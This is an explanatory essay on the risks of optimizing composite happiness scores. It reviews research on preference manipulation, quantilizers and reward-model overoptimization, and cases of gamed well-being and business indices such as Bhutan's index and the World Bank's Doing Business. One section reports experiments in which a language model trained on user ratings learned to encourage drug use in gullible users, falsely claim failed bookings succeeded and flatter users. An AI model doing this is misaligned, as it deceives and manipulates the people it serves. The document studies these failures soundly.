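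Another answer accepts hedonism. The optimizer raises the signs of pleasure, and the state with the strongest signs is the most pleasant only if the signs still rank states correctly at extreme levels. Brain signals and choices may track wanting instead of liking, and Yudkowsky's mannequins showed every sign on Hibbard's list without feeling pleasure. A hedonist therefore has as much reason as anyone to distrust the composite, and can't rely on this answer without a measure of pleasure that stays accurate in states nobody has been in.

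Hedonists also care about pleasure over a whole life. In *Position*, Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) call for language models that serve long-term well-being. They point out that a woman in labour may be in great pain and extremely happy, and that people get used to pleasures. A composite of momentary signs would get such cases wrong even if pleasure were all that mattered. Measuring for longer would help, but the limit argument then applies to whole sequences of states.

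### Systems that learned to influence the people scoring them

The limit argument describes an optimizer with enormous reach, but much weaker systems have already learned to influence the users who score them. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024) describes training a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users played by other language models. In some conversations the user confided a problem, such as a temptation to take drugs. In others the user asked for advice on a risky step, talked politics or tried to book a trip with a broken booking tool.

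The model started out with safety training and behaved well almost everywhere. Within a few rounds of training it was encouraging drug use, agreeing with extreme political views and claiming that failed bookings had gone through. Every simulated user in these runs gave ratings that rewarded such behaviour, which is unrealistic, so the team made only some users gullible in the conversations where users confided in the model. With as few as 2 per cent gullible, the model learned to recognize them from descriptions of their character and encouraged them, but gave everybody else sensible advice, so an average over all users would have looked fine.

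Adding a second judge had mixed results. The team had another model, GPT-4o-mini, veto harmful conversations before they could enter the training data, so a conversation had to both please the user and pass the judge. In the booking conversations, the model stopped lying but learned to talk people out of the trip, for instance by casting doubt on the weather, so that it no longer had to admit that the tool had failed. The extra measure changed which behaviour scored highest, but that behaviour was still dishonest. Mixing in safety examples, up to 75 per cent of the training data, reduced the harm only slightly but improved the model's results on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, so using those tests as further measures would have overstated the progress.

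When Williams and colleagues let the model reason in writing before replying, it nearly always justified the harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being. They caution that this reasoning may not be what produced the advice.

These results are now old and come from small models and simulated users, whose ratings the team designed to reward harmful behavior. They show that training can lead a model to exploit a weakness in its raters, but not how common such weaknesses are. Williams and colleagues point to a study from the same year in which models trained on human ratings learned to mislead real people, though in lower-stakes settings. The April 2025 ChatGPT update, which flattered users, showed a milder form of the problem in a released product.

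Anderson and colleagues cite work from 2025 in which language models endorsed people's questionable accounts of their own situation far more often than other people did. In another study from that year, users readily took personal advice from AI systems, but their well-being did not improve. A 2026 study found that sycophantic models made people less inclined to act for others' benefit and more dependent on the system. The advice study is the most relevant to a composite, because a builder might count willingness to take advice as a sign that the system helps.

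Anderson and colleagues also draw on press reports of users whose conversations fed a growing delusion over days or weeks, some of whom ended up in hospital or jail. These families' accounts can't show how often this happens or how much of it the chatbot caused. None of the systems in the evidence set out to change their users, but training on approval was enough to do so.

### Keeping measures and actions out of reach

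As with euphoriant drugs, the builder can add measures of the person's circumstances, such as the rent. Everitt and colleagues give this some support, finding that richer data can sometimes completely solve the problem of errors in a machine's own sensors. They also rate learning values from stories among the safest methods they compare. A story about addiction, for example, is evidence that doesn't come from someone under the influence.

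An outside measure protects the composite only while the optimizer can't influence that measure. If *w* is the state of the person's surroundings, the composite is a function *h*(*s*, *w*), and an optimizer that can bring about any *s* and any *w* is as unconstrained as it was without the outside measure. A service that sends messages can't alter a landlord's accounts, but it can write to the tenant's sister and change her opinion of how he is doing.

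Anderson and colleagues propose waiting days or weeks, then asking people about regret or checking their progress towards their goals. By then, people have had time to see the consequences. But these measurements are rare and noisy, and it is hard to tell which of many conversations caused the results, so training tends to drift back to signals that arrive after every reply. Weeks of using the service may also have changed how people answer.

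The builder can also block particular actions, which is the most reliable remedy when those actions are easy to recognize, as stimulation is. Blocking doesn't help much with conversation, because Williams and colleagues' model did most of its harm through text alone, and ordinary text is what people want from such a service.

### Judging by the person as they were before

If a service can change what people want, its builder has to decide whether to judge it by their original preferences or their new ones. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) illustrate this choice in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* with Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. If the system shows him some anyway, he comes to believe them and wants more. In their model, the first exposure scores −100 by Bob's original preferences, and each later one scores +100 by his new preferences.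 Over three or more exposures, a system that maximizes the sum of Bob's scores at each moment does best by converting him. Carroll and colleagues also prove, for a simple class of cases, that if the average score a person gives after being influenced is high enough, influencing them always increases the total score over a long enough period.

Using Bob's original preferences throughout protects him if he starts as a sceptic. If he starts as a believer, the system should, under this rule, keep him one and even bring him back if he begins to doubt. Carroll and colleagues, who compare eight rules, call this lock-in. The rule also doesn't always prevent influence. They adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life. Judged by his original ambition, the system should push him into poetry and keep him there, even though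 he scores each later day at −10.

| Whose judgement counts | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| The person at each moment | It pays to make people easier to satisfy |
| The person at the end | Earlier objections count for nothing |
| The person at the start | Lock-in, and sometimes influence anyway |
| The person as they would have become without the system | The system can't help anyone change for the better beyond that |
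| The person at each moment, if the system leaves their preferences to develop as they otherwise would | Often only doing nothing is allowed |
| The person now, looking one step ahead | Quick tricks such as clickbait still pay |
| One version that the builder considers correct | The builder has to make the value judgement |
| Every version, each of which must find the result at least as good as doing nothing | Often only doing nothing qualifies |

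The rule that every version of the person must agree is like the minimum rule, but applied to versions of a person instead of measures. It is also too cautious in the same way. A good therapist might fail the rule, because a patient deep in an unhealthy way of thinking may not want to lose it.

Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight notions of alignment they compare either permit undesirable influence or are too cautious to be practical. They remain hopeful because people help each other in acceptable ways without any theory of changing selves. A happiness service could follow their example by asking users at the start which changes in themselves they would welcome. A smoker, for instance, could say that they want to stop wanting cigarettes.

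### Penalties for changing what people want

A builder can also keep the composite and subtract a penalty when the system changes people. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, using simulated users who chose items from a feed. Each user's taste was a direction on a circle and could drift over time. Users with certain tastes chose more predictably, so a system that maximized long-term engagement did well by steering them toward those tastes.

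The penalty worked by scoring each chosen item two more times. One score measured how much the item would have appealed to the user's starting tastes. The other measured its appeal to the tastes the user would have developed with a random feed, which stood in for life without the system. The penalized system maximized the sum of all three scores, weighted equally.

| System | Engagement | By starting tastes | By tastes after a random feed | Sum |
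|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-term, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-term, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Long-term, penalized | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

(The sums differ slightly from the parts because of rounding.) The system with the most engagement had changed users so much that their former selves would have got nothing from its choices. The penalty reduced engagement by nearly 30 per cent. Carroll and colleagues describe this loss as slight, but most companies would consider it important. The penalized system's gain in the sum is less impressive than it looks because the system was trained on exactly that sum.

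In practice nobody can see users' tastes, so the team also trained a model to infer them from past clicks, and used it to train new systems and evaluate them. The inferred scores overestimated the unpenalized system, giving it a sum of 7.17 when its true sum was 3.36, but they still ranked it below the penalized one. The team can't say whether the method would work on real people, whose preferences change in more complicated ways.

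For a happiness composite, the main difficulty is choosing a baseline to compare people with. A random feed is a poor baseline for a good life, and a penalty on all change would count against grief counselling, language lessons and falling in love. Carroll and colleagues accept that their method will penalize some harmless systems, because it treats a change as safe only if someone has listed it.

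### Optimizing less hard

A builder can also leave the score unchanged and have the optimizer search less thoroughly. Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a way to do this that she called a quantilizer. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) introduces it with the example of a system whose task is to make money on the stock market, regardless of whether it causes a crash. A quantilizer starts from a collection of actions that people already trust, ranks them by score, and picks one at random from the top fraction *q*. The earlier table of guaranteed gains from keeping the best few actions used the same procedure.

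The guarantee here comes from the randomness. Picking from the top fraction *q* can't make any action more than 1/*q* times as likely as it was in the trusted collection. If harm is never negative, then

expected harm ≤ (1/*q*) × average harm in the trusted collection.

Suppose a city's social workers have a record of ordinary actions, and one action in 10,000 does 500 units of harm, where a unit is one standard deviation of the benefit from ordinary actions. The average harm is 0.05 units. Picking at random from the top-scoring tenth gives an expected harm of at most 0.5 units and, if the score is otherwise accurate, an average benefit 1.75 units above the ordinary average. Picking from the top hundredth raises that benefit to 2.67 units, but the expected harm could reach 5. Taking the single highest-scoring action in 10,000 could mean choosing the harmful one every time. *Embedded Agency*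 compares the safe case to picking blindly from a large heap of apples with one rotten apple in it.

The method is only as safe as the trusted collection. Everitt and colleagues find that quantilizers resist corrupted rewards when states with high true reward greatly outnumber corrupt ones. The earlier invented example doesn't meet this condition, because four of the 14 actions that strongly raised every measure worked directly on the nervous system.

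Repetition weakens the guarantee too. If a service picks each day's message from the top tenth, any one unwise message becomes at most ten times as likely as it would be without the selection. A run of thirty flattering messages can become up to 10³⁰ times as likely, so the bound is too loose to limit harm that builds up over a month. Ranking whole months of messages and choosing from the top tenth would restore the factor of ten, but the builder would need a large record of trusted months.

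*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) doubts that weak optimization is worthwhile, because it limits everything a system does, good or bad. It favors shortening the planning horizon, so that training never rewards a system for outcomes beyond a set time. It describes a 2025 experiment that combined this kind of training with approval of each step to prevent language models from cheating through multi-step plans. That should help against a service that slowly makes its users dependent. But in the user-feedback experiment, the model learned to manipulate people in conversations of only one or two turns. Flattery can win approval immediately, so a short horizon doesn't remove it as long as the approval comes from the person who enjoys being flattered.

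### How much pressure a crude score can take

A composite of happiness measures will always be crude, so it matters how hard anyone can optimize it before it does harm. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) compare two robots. One has untrained controls and knows nothing about the world or its task, so it falls over and lies there. The other is supremely capable but has an arbitrary goal, so it might rearrange the world. They call an outcome catastrophic if its value falls below a threshold between the values of these two outcomes, which makes a catastrophe worse than doing nothing useful.

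They then ask how much a score must convey about the true goal before a very capable optimizer can safely maximize it. Under their assumptions the answer, in bits, is at least

(1/*a*) × [*v* log₂(*v*/*u*) + (1 − *v*) log₂((1 − *v*)/(1 − *u*))].

Here *v* is the safety threshold, *u* is roughly the value that comes from maximizing an arbitrary goal, and *a* is the best chance a capable optimizer has of bringing about any one outcome. A small *a* makes the requirement large because the score has to rank many safe outcomes, in case most of them are impossible.

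Marklund and colleagues suggest that a realistic task could require millions or billions of terabytes. The figure depends on how rare safe outcomes are. With *a* at one in a million, *v* = 0.5 and *u* = 0.01, the formula gives about 2.3 million bits, or less than 300 kilobytes. This is a minimum, so the real requirement could be higher, but the theorem alone doesn't show that a safe score is infeasible. The theorem also assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of others. Marklund and colleagues relax this assumption by grouping similar outcomes together, but argue that doing so helps little.

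Their other result is more encouraging, and they call it Goldilocks' Law. They penalize an optimizer for departing from a harmless starting behaviour, and write λ for the weight on the score relative to that penalty. The optimizer then chooses each action with a probability proportional to

(its starting probability) × *e*^(λ × score).

At λ = 0 the optimizer keeps its starting behaviour, and as λ grows it approaches full maximization. Marklund and colleagues prove that however few bits the builder can supply, some score, used with some λ above zero, does better than the starting behaviour.

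To see the pattern in the four invented actions, suppose the service uses the minimum rule for its scores and initially chooses help with sleep 30 per cent of the time, a friend's visit 30 per cent, coaching 39.99 per cent and direct stimulation 0.01 per cent.

| λ | Chance of stimulation | Average true benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | 0.66 |
| 2 | 0.3% | 0.83 |
| 3 | 1.4% | 0.87 |
| 4 | 6% | 0.82 |
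| 5 | 23% | 0.51 |
| 6 | 57% | −0.14 |
| 8 | 96% | −0.92 |

Moderate pressure helps because the minimum rule correctly ranks sleep and visits above coaching. Beyond λ = 3, the service chooses the rare harmful action increasingly often, and the benefit quickly disappears. If the service uses the mean of the four scores instead, true benefit falls as soon as λ rises above zero, because the mean favors coaching. So some crude scores have no useful range. The theorem guarantees that a suitable score exists but doesn't identify it or locate its peak, and a real service has no data on true benefit with which to find them.

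Marklund and colleagues note that developers already limit optimization pressure in similar ways, by keeping a trained model close to its original version or by stopping training early. Both methods also limit how much good the system can do. They suggest instead updating the score as the system works, by watching how people react and asking them about doubtful outcomes. A happiness service that did this would have to ask the person it had been acting on. If it had already turned Bob into a believer, he would tell it that it was right.

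## Well-being indices that governments adopted as goals

Governments also act on the people whose happiness they measure, and several have published composite well-being indices for years. Officials worry about elections, budgets and international rankings, so these indices show how people behave when a score matters to them. Researchers have described many ways to game a national happiness index, but the best-documented case of people falsifying a composite index involved one that measured business regulation.

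### Bhutan's Gross National Happiness index

In the 1970s Bhutan's fourth king, Jigme Singye Wangchuck, said that gross national happiness mattered more than gross domestic product. The Gross National Happiness index dates from 2010. *GNH 2022* (Ura, Alkire and colleagues, 2023) describes its latest edition, for which interviewers questioned 11,052 people aged 15 and over between April and July 2022. The index groups 33 indicators into nine equally weighted domains: psychological well-being, health, education, time use, culture, governance, community, ecology and living standards. Each domain's weight is split among its two to four indicators.

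Every indicator has a sufficiency cut-off. A person either reaches it or doesn't, and going far beyond it earns nothing extra.

| Indicator | A person has enough if they | Share of total weight |
|---|---|---|
| Sleep | sleep at least eight hours | 5.6% |
| Life satisfaction | score at least 19 on a scale from 5 to 25 | 3.7% |
| Schooling | completed six years | 3.3% |
| Donation | gave 10% of household income and volunteered three days in the past year | 3.3% |
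| Government performance | score at least 28 out of 35 when rating public services | 1.1% |

Adding up the weights of the indicators on which a person has enough gives a sufficiency score between 0 and 100 per cent. Anyone at 66 per cent or above counts as happy, and everyone else as "not yet happy". The index is then

GNH = *H* + (1 − *H*) × *A*,

where *H* is the share of people who count as happy and *A* is the average sufficiency score of the rest. In 2022, *H* was 48.1 per cent and *A* was 57.9 per cent, so the index was 0.481 + 0.519 × 0.579 = 0.781.

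The table shows how the index has changed. The last column, the plain average of everyone's sufficiency score, is an unofficial figure calculated from the breakdown by level of happiness in *GNH Indicators for GNH Index & GNH of Business Assessment*. These slides come from the Centre for Bhutan & GNH Studies, the government research centre that runs the survey.

| Year | Index | Happy | Below 50% sufficiency | Plain average score |
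|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 0.743 | 40.9% | 10.4% | 63.2% |
| 2015 | 0.756 | 43.4% | 8.8% | 63.8% |
| 2022 | 0.781 | 48.1% | 6.4% | 65.0% |

No later Gross National Happiness (GNH) score exists. The Centre for Bhutan & GNH Studies plans its next survey for 2027 and has posted the current questionnaire online for public comment.

### What the formula rewards

A person with a sufficiency score of 65 per cent adds 0.65 to the national total, and one with 66 per cent adds 1. Raising someone from 65 to 66 per cent therefore increases the index about as much as raising someone else from 30 to 65. A government that wanted a higher score as cheaply as possible would help people just below the line and neglect the worst off. Schools have behaved this way under a similar rule. The economists Derek Neal and Diane Whitmore Schanzenbach found that when Chicago began to judge schools by how many pupils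 passed a test, pupils in the middle gained and the weakest did not.

Bhutan's figures show little sign that officials looked only at people near the 66 per cent line, since the share of people with less than half of the conditions fell from 10.4 to 6.4 per cent. But the line exaggerates the trend. Between 2010 and 2022 the index rose by 3.8 points on a scale of 100, while the plain average rose by 1.8. Roughly half of the official improvement comes from counting people as having every condition once they cross the line. This rule also hides losses, since the index doesn't change when someone drops from 95 per cent to 70.

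Very little of Bhutan's index concerns how people feel. Life satisfaction, positive emotions and negative emotions together carry 7.4 per cent of the weight, and a questionnaire on mental distress adds 3.3 per cent. A person could fall short on all four and still count as happy, because the threshold allows for missing about a third of the total. *Gross National Happiness*, a guide from the Oxford Poverty and Human Development Initiative, which helped design the index, explains that the Buddhist understanding of happiness is much broader than the Western one. That is a reasonable choice for a country, but it makes the index a poor anchor for a builder who means happiness as a feeling.

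Two design choices in Bhutan's Gross National Happiness Index would suit any composite. Its designers looked for relatively uncorrelated indicators within each domain, and according to OPHI they gave subjective indicators far lighter weights than objective ones. A respondent who wants to punish the government by rating its services badly can therefore lower their own score by only 1.1 points. The lighter weights limit the influence of easily manipulated measures, but they offer less protection than they appear to, because even the "objective" indicators are mostly answers to an interviewer's questions.

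Because the index uses cut-offs, the same false answers can lower it or leave it unchanged. A respondent who scores 80 per cent and understates both life satisfaction and health loses 4.8 points, which does not affect the index. The same understatement takes a respondent from 70 to 65.2 per cent, below the cut-off for being counted as happy, so that person adds 0.65 to the total instead of 1. If one respondent in twenty did this from a score of 70, the index would fall by about 0.017, more than it rose between 2010 and 2015.

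The 2022 survey overrepresented women, which lowered the index. Women made up 62.7 per cent of the weighted sample but only 47.5 per cent of the population aged 15 and over, and their index was 0.762 against 0.814 for men. Weighting the sexes by their share of the population gives about 0.789 instead of 0.781. Ura and colleagues warn that the survey was not designed to represent each sex separately, so this correction is rough. Still, the error suggests that officials were not trying to inflate the index, since they would probably have corrected it if they were.

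### How the score reaches decisions

Bhutan built the indicators of its Gross National Happiness Index into the goals of its twelfth Five-Year Plan, and as of 2023 the government had begun to work index values into the formula that divides money among districts. If a low score brings more money, as a high poverty rate might, the formula would unintentionally reward districts for appearing unhappy. District scores ranged from 0.708 in Tashi Yangtse to 0.869 in Bumthang, a gap wide enough to give districts reason to dispute the results.

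The most direct use is a screening tool, introduced in 2008, that rates a proposed policy on a list of aspects of well-being. Under the Gross National Happiness Commission's *Protocol for Policy Formulation*, the ministry that proposed a policy first met with the secretariat of the Commission, which was then the central planning agency, to discuss which indicators were relevant. This gave the ministry a chance to argue against inconvenient ones. The ministry and the secretariat then screened the draft separately.

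A presentation by the Gross National Happiness Commission describes the screening of a renewable energy policy, which passed with scores of 86.46 from the ministry and 83.40 from the Commission. Both sets of raters had marked it below 3, the neutral point on the tool's four-point scale, on equity, corruption, equality before the courts, gender equality and stress. The presentation lists these as things to improve, but better marks elsewhere made up for them. Under a minimum rule, the policy would have failed, and so would nearly any policy that affected many aspects of life.

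According to *Gross National Happiness Commission officially dissolves* (2022), a report from the national broadcaster BBS, Bhutan's government closed the Commission in October 2022 and divided its work between the Cabinet and the Finance Ministry. The Bhutanese, a newspaper, quotes an unnamed source who feared that politicians would now announce policies without the old scrutiny. The source also said that the Cabinet had never overturned a policy that had been through the Commission, which may mean that the process was thorough or that objections were settled before a vote. Preparations for the thirteenth Five-Year Plan also shifted towards the economy, aiming to make Bhutan a high-income country within ten years. Ura and colleagues argue for "refocusing on GNH" in their overview.

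Bhutan is therefore only weak evidence about what happens to a happiness index when a government is under pressure to raise it. Bhutan has tracked the index, cited it and planned with it, but the government's survival has never depended on that number alone.

### Averages, targets and dashboards elsewhere

The United Nations Development Programme's Human Development Index combines life expectancy, schooling and income. Until 2010 it was the arithmetic mean of the three, each rescaled from 0 to 1, so a country could offset any shortfall in one with an equal gain in another. The 2010 edition switched to the geometric mean, the cube root of their product. A low score in one now lowers the index more than it did before, though less than it would under the minimum rule.

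Martin Ravallion, then an economist at the World Bank, objected that the new formula contained trade-offs that few readers would notice or accept. They can be worked out by asking how much extra income would leave the index unchanged if life expectancy fell by a year. With the scales of the 2010 edition the answer is

*Y* × ln(*Y*/163) / (*L* − 20),

where *Y* is yearly income per head in dollars, *L* is life expectancy, and 163 and 20 are the values at which the two scales start.

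| Country | Income per head | Life expectancy | A year of life, geometric mean | A year of life, arithmetic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zimbabwe | $176 | 47 | $0.50 | $18 |
| Qatar | $79,426 | 76 | $8,800 | $8,200 |

Zimbabwe could lose a whole year of life expectancy and keep the same overall score if incomes grew by 0.3 per cent. Such a small rise is enough because Zimbabwe's income of $176 per person was barely above the zero point of the income scale, so its income score was close to zero and a few cents raised it by a large proportion. With the zero point at $100, which the UN adopted later, offsetting the lost year would take about $3.70 per person. A rule that protects the weakest component therefore depends on a sensible choice of zero point, as the minimum rule did.

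Defenders of the index deny that its formula puts a price on life. They reply that income represents everything a decent life needs besides health and schooling, and that a dollar does much more for a poor person than for a rich one. Ravallion's point still holds, because a finance minister who wants to raise the country's ranking will treat the trade-off as a price whether or not the designers intended one. He argued that another formula could limit substitution between the index's components without placing such a low value on longevity in poor countries.

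Dubai chose a simpler measure. In 2014 its government began to install "happiness meters", screens and web buttons on which people who have just used a public service press a happy, neutral or unhappy face. It then set a target of 95 per cent happiness by 2021. The meter measures only satisfaction with a transaction, and only among people who choose to respond. Suppose 800 of an office's 1,000 customers are pleased. If the clerks invite pleased customers to vote and half of them do, while only a tenth of the others vote, the office gets 400 happy faces and 20 unhappy ones, a score of 95 per cent. It would meet the target without serving anybody better. This example is hypothetical, but the meter's design would allow it.

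The New Zealand Treasury's Living Standards Framework sets out indicators in twelve domains of people's lives, such as health, housing, safety and time with family, without combining them into a total. A 2020 law required the government to say which well-being objectives guided its budget, and the Treasury to report on the state of well-being at least every four years. The Treasury published the first of these reports in 2022. The government elected in 2023 later proposed removing both requirements.

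When a government reports well-being domains without a total, there is no single figure to inflate, and nobody has to defend a set of weights in public. But ministers who divide a budget still weigh health against housing, without writing the weights down. They can also choose which domains to talk about. If each of twelve domains were equally likely to rise or fall, independently of the others, the chance that none rose would be one in 4,096, so a minister would almost always have good news to announce.

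### Why an official index might lose its meaning

In *Subjective Well-Being and Policy* (2013), the economists Bruno Frey and Jana Gallus argue that a national happiness index stops being trustworthy as soon as a government makes raising it the official goal, because the index then determines whether the government looks successful. They accept that answers to ordinary happiness surveys are fairly reliable, since random influences such as the weather cancel out over thousands of answers.

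One problem with making a happiness index a government goal is that people may misreport their happiness for political reasons. A left-wing voter under a right-wing government has a reason to claim to be less happy than she is, and a right-wing voter has a reason to exaggerate. Nobody can check their answers, so only conscience discourages lying. People in the same political camp misreport in the same direction, so their errors don't cancel out as errors caused by the weather do. Frey and Gallus say that the direction of the overall distortion can't be known in advance, because it depends on the size of the camps and how much each misreports.

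One respondent among 11,000 can hardly move a national average, so probably few people would lie about their happiness to influence it. People are more likely to lie to express a grievance, but such answers can be hard to tell from honest ones. In the United States, where no happiness index was at stake, Republicans reported being much less happy for about a week after losing the 2012 presidential election, and they may have been answering honestly.

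The other change is in how governments behave, and *Political economy of happiness* (Frey and Gallus, 2013) treats it as the more important. Politicians who fear losing an election can reduce unemployment, which would raise happiness, or they can manipulate the index. The table lists the methods of manipulation that Frey and Gallus predict, each beside the nearest real case they offer. The first case comes from the economist Angus Deaton, who studied Americans' answers to a polling company.

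| What a government could do to a happiness index | Nearest documented case |
|---|---|
| Move political questions to after the happiness question, or hold the survey in spring | Deaton found that asking about politics first lowered reported well-being |
| Leave out prisoners or immigrants, and include visitors | Unemployment figures that omit people out of work for a long time |
| Chase contented people who didn't reply, and let the others go | None |
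| Replace the index with a more flattering one | Italy adding part of its shadow economy to national income |
| Delete or invent answers | Argentina reporting inflation of 9.7 per cent when it was close to 24 |

They consider a government that hands out a pill to raise happiness, which would make the euphoriant drug from the earlier sections public policy.

None of the cases in the right-hand column involves a government manipulating a happiness index. Deaton's case shows that the answers are easy to shift, but no government was shifting them. Frey and Gallus acknowledge that there is little research on how far governments manipulate statistics. They expect a happiness index to be more vulnerable to manipulation than inflation or unemployment figures, because all the political attention would fall on one number and there would be no observable fact to check it against. Outsiders could detect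 Argentina's manipulation of its inflation figures by checking prices in shops.

Their argument is strongest for the case they describe, in which a government's only aim is to raise one index built on one kind of question. No country has tried that. Their remedies include free media, competing parties and a statistical office as independent as a central bank. They also recommend using many indicators, because politicians find it hard to distort all of them at once and observers can spot a figure that doesn't fit the rest.

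### Gaming that somebody has caught

Satisfaction surveys whose results have consequences give Frey and Gallus some support. In the United Kingdom's National Student Survey, final-year students rate their courses, and the results feed into university league tables. In 2008 a recording showed psychology staff at Kingston University urging students to answer favourably, because a poor ranking would make their degrees worth less to employers. The funding council removed the department's results from that year's survey. In 2017, when the government planned to use the survey in ratings linked to tuition fees, the national students' union called a boycott. At twelve institutions, including Oxford and Cambridge, fewer than half of the students replied, so their results were not published. Both groups reacted to how the survey was used, but in opposite directions, which supports the claim that nobody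 can predict which way the distortion will go.

The best-documented case of a composite index being manipulated from the inside is the World Bank's *Doing Business*, which did not measure well-being. From 2003 it compared how easy the rules made it to run a company, and by the end it covered 190 economies. A country's score was the plain average of its scores on ten topics, such as starting a business, getting credit and paying taxes. Governments cared a great deal about the ranking. India's government aimed for the top 50, and the country climbed from 142nd to 63rd in five years.

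Some of the effort to climb the ranking was legitimate but narrow. The Bank measured the rules for a standard imaginary company in a country's largest city or, in the most populous countries, its two largest, so a government could improve its score by changing those rules there. Mary Hallward-Driemeier and Lant Pritchett compared the time that procedures should take by law with the time that real firms reported and found almost no relationship. Where officials grant favours case by case, the written rules do little to predict what a firm will go through.

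Other changes were not legitimate. The Bank's board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate, and the firm reported in September 2021. China had ranked 78th, and its government had complained about the ranking while the Bank's leaders were seeking support for a capital increase. The draft of the 2018 edition put China at 85th. Staff tried adding Hong Kong's data and using only the better of Beijing and Shanghai, among other methods. In the end they changed the data on three topics, which added nearly one point out of 100 and returned China to 78th. WilmerHale attributed the changes to pressure from the office of the Bank's president, Jim Yong Kim, and from its chief executive, Kristalina Georgieva. Georgieva, by then head of the International Monetary Fund, rejected this account and kept her post after the Fund's board reviewed it. In the 2020 edition, staff altered Saudi Arabia's data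 so that Jordan would not lead the list of most improved countries. The Bank abandoned the index the day it published the findings.

Two of the manoeuvres that staff considered, changing who counts and changing the method, are on Frey and Gallus's list for happiness. The case also weakens the idea that having many components protects a composite. Falsifying three of the ten topics was enough, because a change in any component changes the average, and countries in the middle of the ranking were so close together that one point moved a country seven places. One team held all the data, so anyone who could pressure that team could influence every component. Ten measures from ten offices that answer to different people would have been harder to manipulate.

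The Bank's replacement, *Business Ready*, first appeared in 2024. It surveys firms as well as legal experts and publishes separate scores without an overall ranking. Governments therefore no longer have an overall ranking to compete over, though a minister may still press for a better score on any one topic.

### Weights from people's own choices

Officials who choose the weights of a composite can choose them to suit themselves. The economists Daniel Benjamin, Kristen Cooper, Ori Heffetz and Miles Kimball propose to take them from the public instead. Their method starts with a long list of aspects of life, and respondents say how they are doing on each. Respondents also choose between hypothetical pairs of changes, such as slightly better health with slightly less free time, or the reverse. From many such choices a statistician can estimate how much a small improvement in each aspect is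 worth relative to the others. The change in a person's well-being is then

*w*₁ × (change in aspect 1) + *w*₂ × (change in aspect 2) + …,

where each *w* is the estimated worth of one more point.

In 2014, Benjamin, Heffetz, Kimball and Nichole Szembrot published a trial of the method that covered 136 aspects of well-being and about 4,600 Americans. Happiness and life satisfaction received high weights, but so did aspects related to family, health, security, values and freedom. People evidently want things that a question about happiness doesn't fully cover, which counts against any index built on that question alone.

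Suppose people value a point of health three times as much as a point of enjoyment, and a policy raises enjoyment by 4 points while lowering health by 2. The policy scores 4 − 2 = +2 with equal weights but 4 − 6 = −2 with people's own weights. A government that had been raising its index with cheap entertainment would see the index fall. It would also find it harder to switch to an index that made it look better after a bad year, if the procedure for finding the weights was public and fixed beforehand. The long list also makes it less likely that something important, such as freedom, has no weight at all.

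Adding overlapping aspects to the list can inflate the score. If officials add "joy" and "fun" to the example, each with the same weight as enjoyment and each also rising by 4 points, the score changes from −2 to 12 − 6 = +6. Whoever draws up the list decides how much overlap to allow, which Benjamin and colleagues recognize as a difficulty for their proposal. They also recognize that people use scales differently, so that one person's 7 may be another's 5, and have worked on extra questions to correct for this.

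The weights hold only for small changes from people's current circumstances. Someone who would give up a lot of free time for better health today may feel differently after years of a policy based on that preference. A government trying hard to raise the index would need to survey people repeatedly to update the weights, but its policies would already have changed the people it was surveying.

Better weights don't prevent false answers. A voter who wants to lower the index can take a point off every aspect, just as they could with a single question. Better weights also don't stop a government from surveying on a holiday, leaving out prisoners or altering the file. Asking people to choose between hypothetical options adds another problem, because those who know that the results will guide public spending can overstate how much they care about whatever they want funded. Asking one group for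 the weights and another for their current state would keep any respondent from influencing both, but each group would still know how its answers would be used.

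## Testing a combination before relying on it

The World Bank learned how easily people could falsify its business index only after governments had competed over the ranking for more than fifteen years. A builder can look for weaknesses sooner by deliberately optimizing the composite on a small scale and checking whether its gains also show up in evidence the optimizer never used.

### Keeping one measure out of the score

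In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) introduced the design that the experiments on cautious rules later followed. They treated the scores of a "gold standard" reward model with 6 billion parameters as the truth. This model labelled the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs, and they trained much smaller proxies on those labels. They then optimized a language model's answers against one proxy, with increasing pressure, and scored the same answers with the gold model.

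The proxy's score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. To measure pressure, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which expresses how far a model's answers have moved from those it gave originally. When the optimizer picks the best of *n* answers, the divergence is

log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*,

or about 1.4 for the best of 10, 3.6 for the best of 100 and 5.9 for the best of 1,000. With *d* as its square root, the gold score follows

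*d* × (α − β*d*).

Here α sets how fast the gold score rises at first and β how fast the damage grows, so the score peaks at *d* = α/(2β). Gao and colleagues chose this formula using searches of up to 1,000 answers, then tested it on searches of up to 60,000.

Nobody has a gold standard for happiness, so the builder leaves one measure out of the score and tracks it as a check. If regressional Goodhart is the only problem, and the true values and the noise are both normally distributed, the held-out measure should rise by a steady fraction of the score's gain. Gao and colleagues conclude that noise of this kind can't make the gold score fall. A steady but smaller rise in the held-out measure is therefore normal, but leveling off or falling is a sign of a different failure.

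The choice of which measure to hold back matters, since a questionnaire that users fill in on the same phone may rise along with the others, as the held-back ratings did in the experiment with euphoric images for language models. A builder with enough volunteers can repeat the trial several times, leaving out a different measure each time. If smiles rise when they count towards the score and stay flat when they don't, the optimizer is probably producing smiles without making anyone happier.

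The trial also needs sensible levels of pressure. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, repeated the design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. They found that the achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log *M*, *K*),

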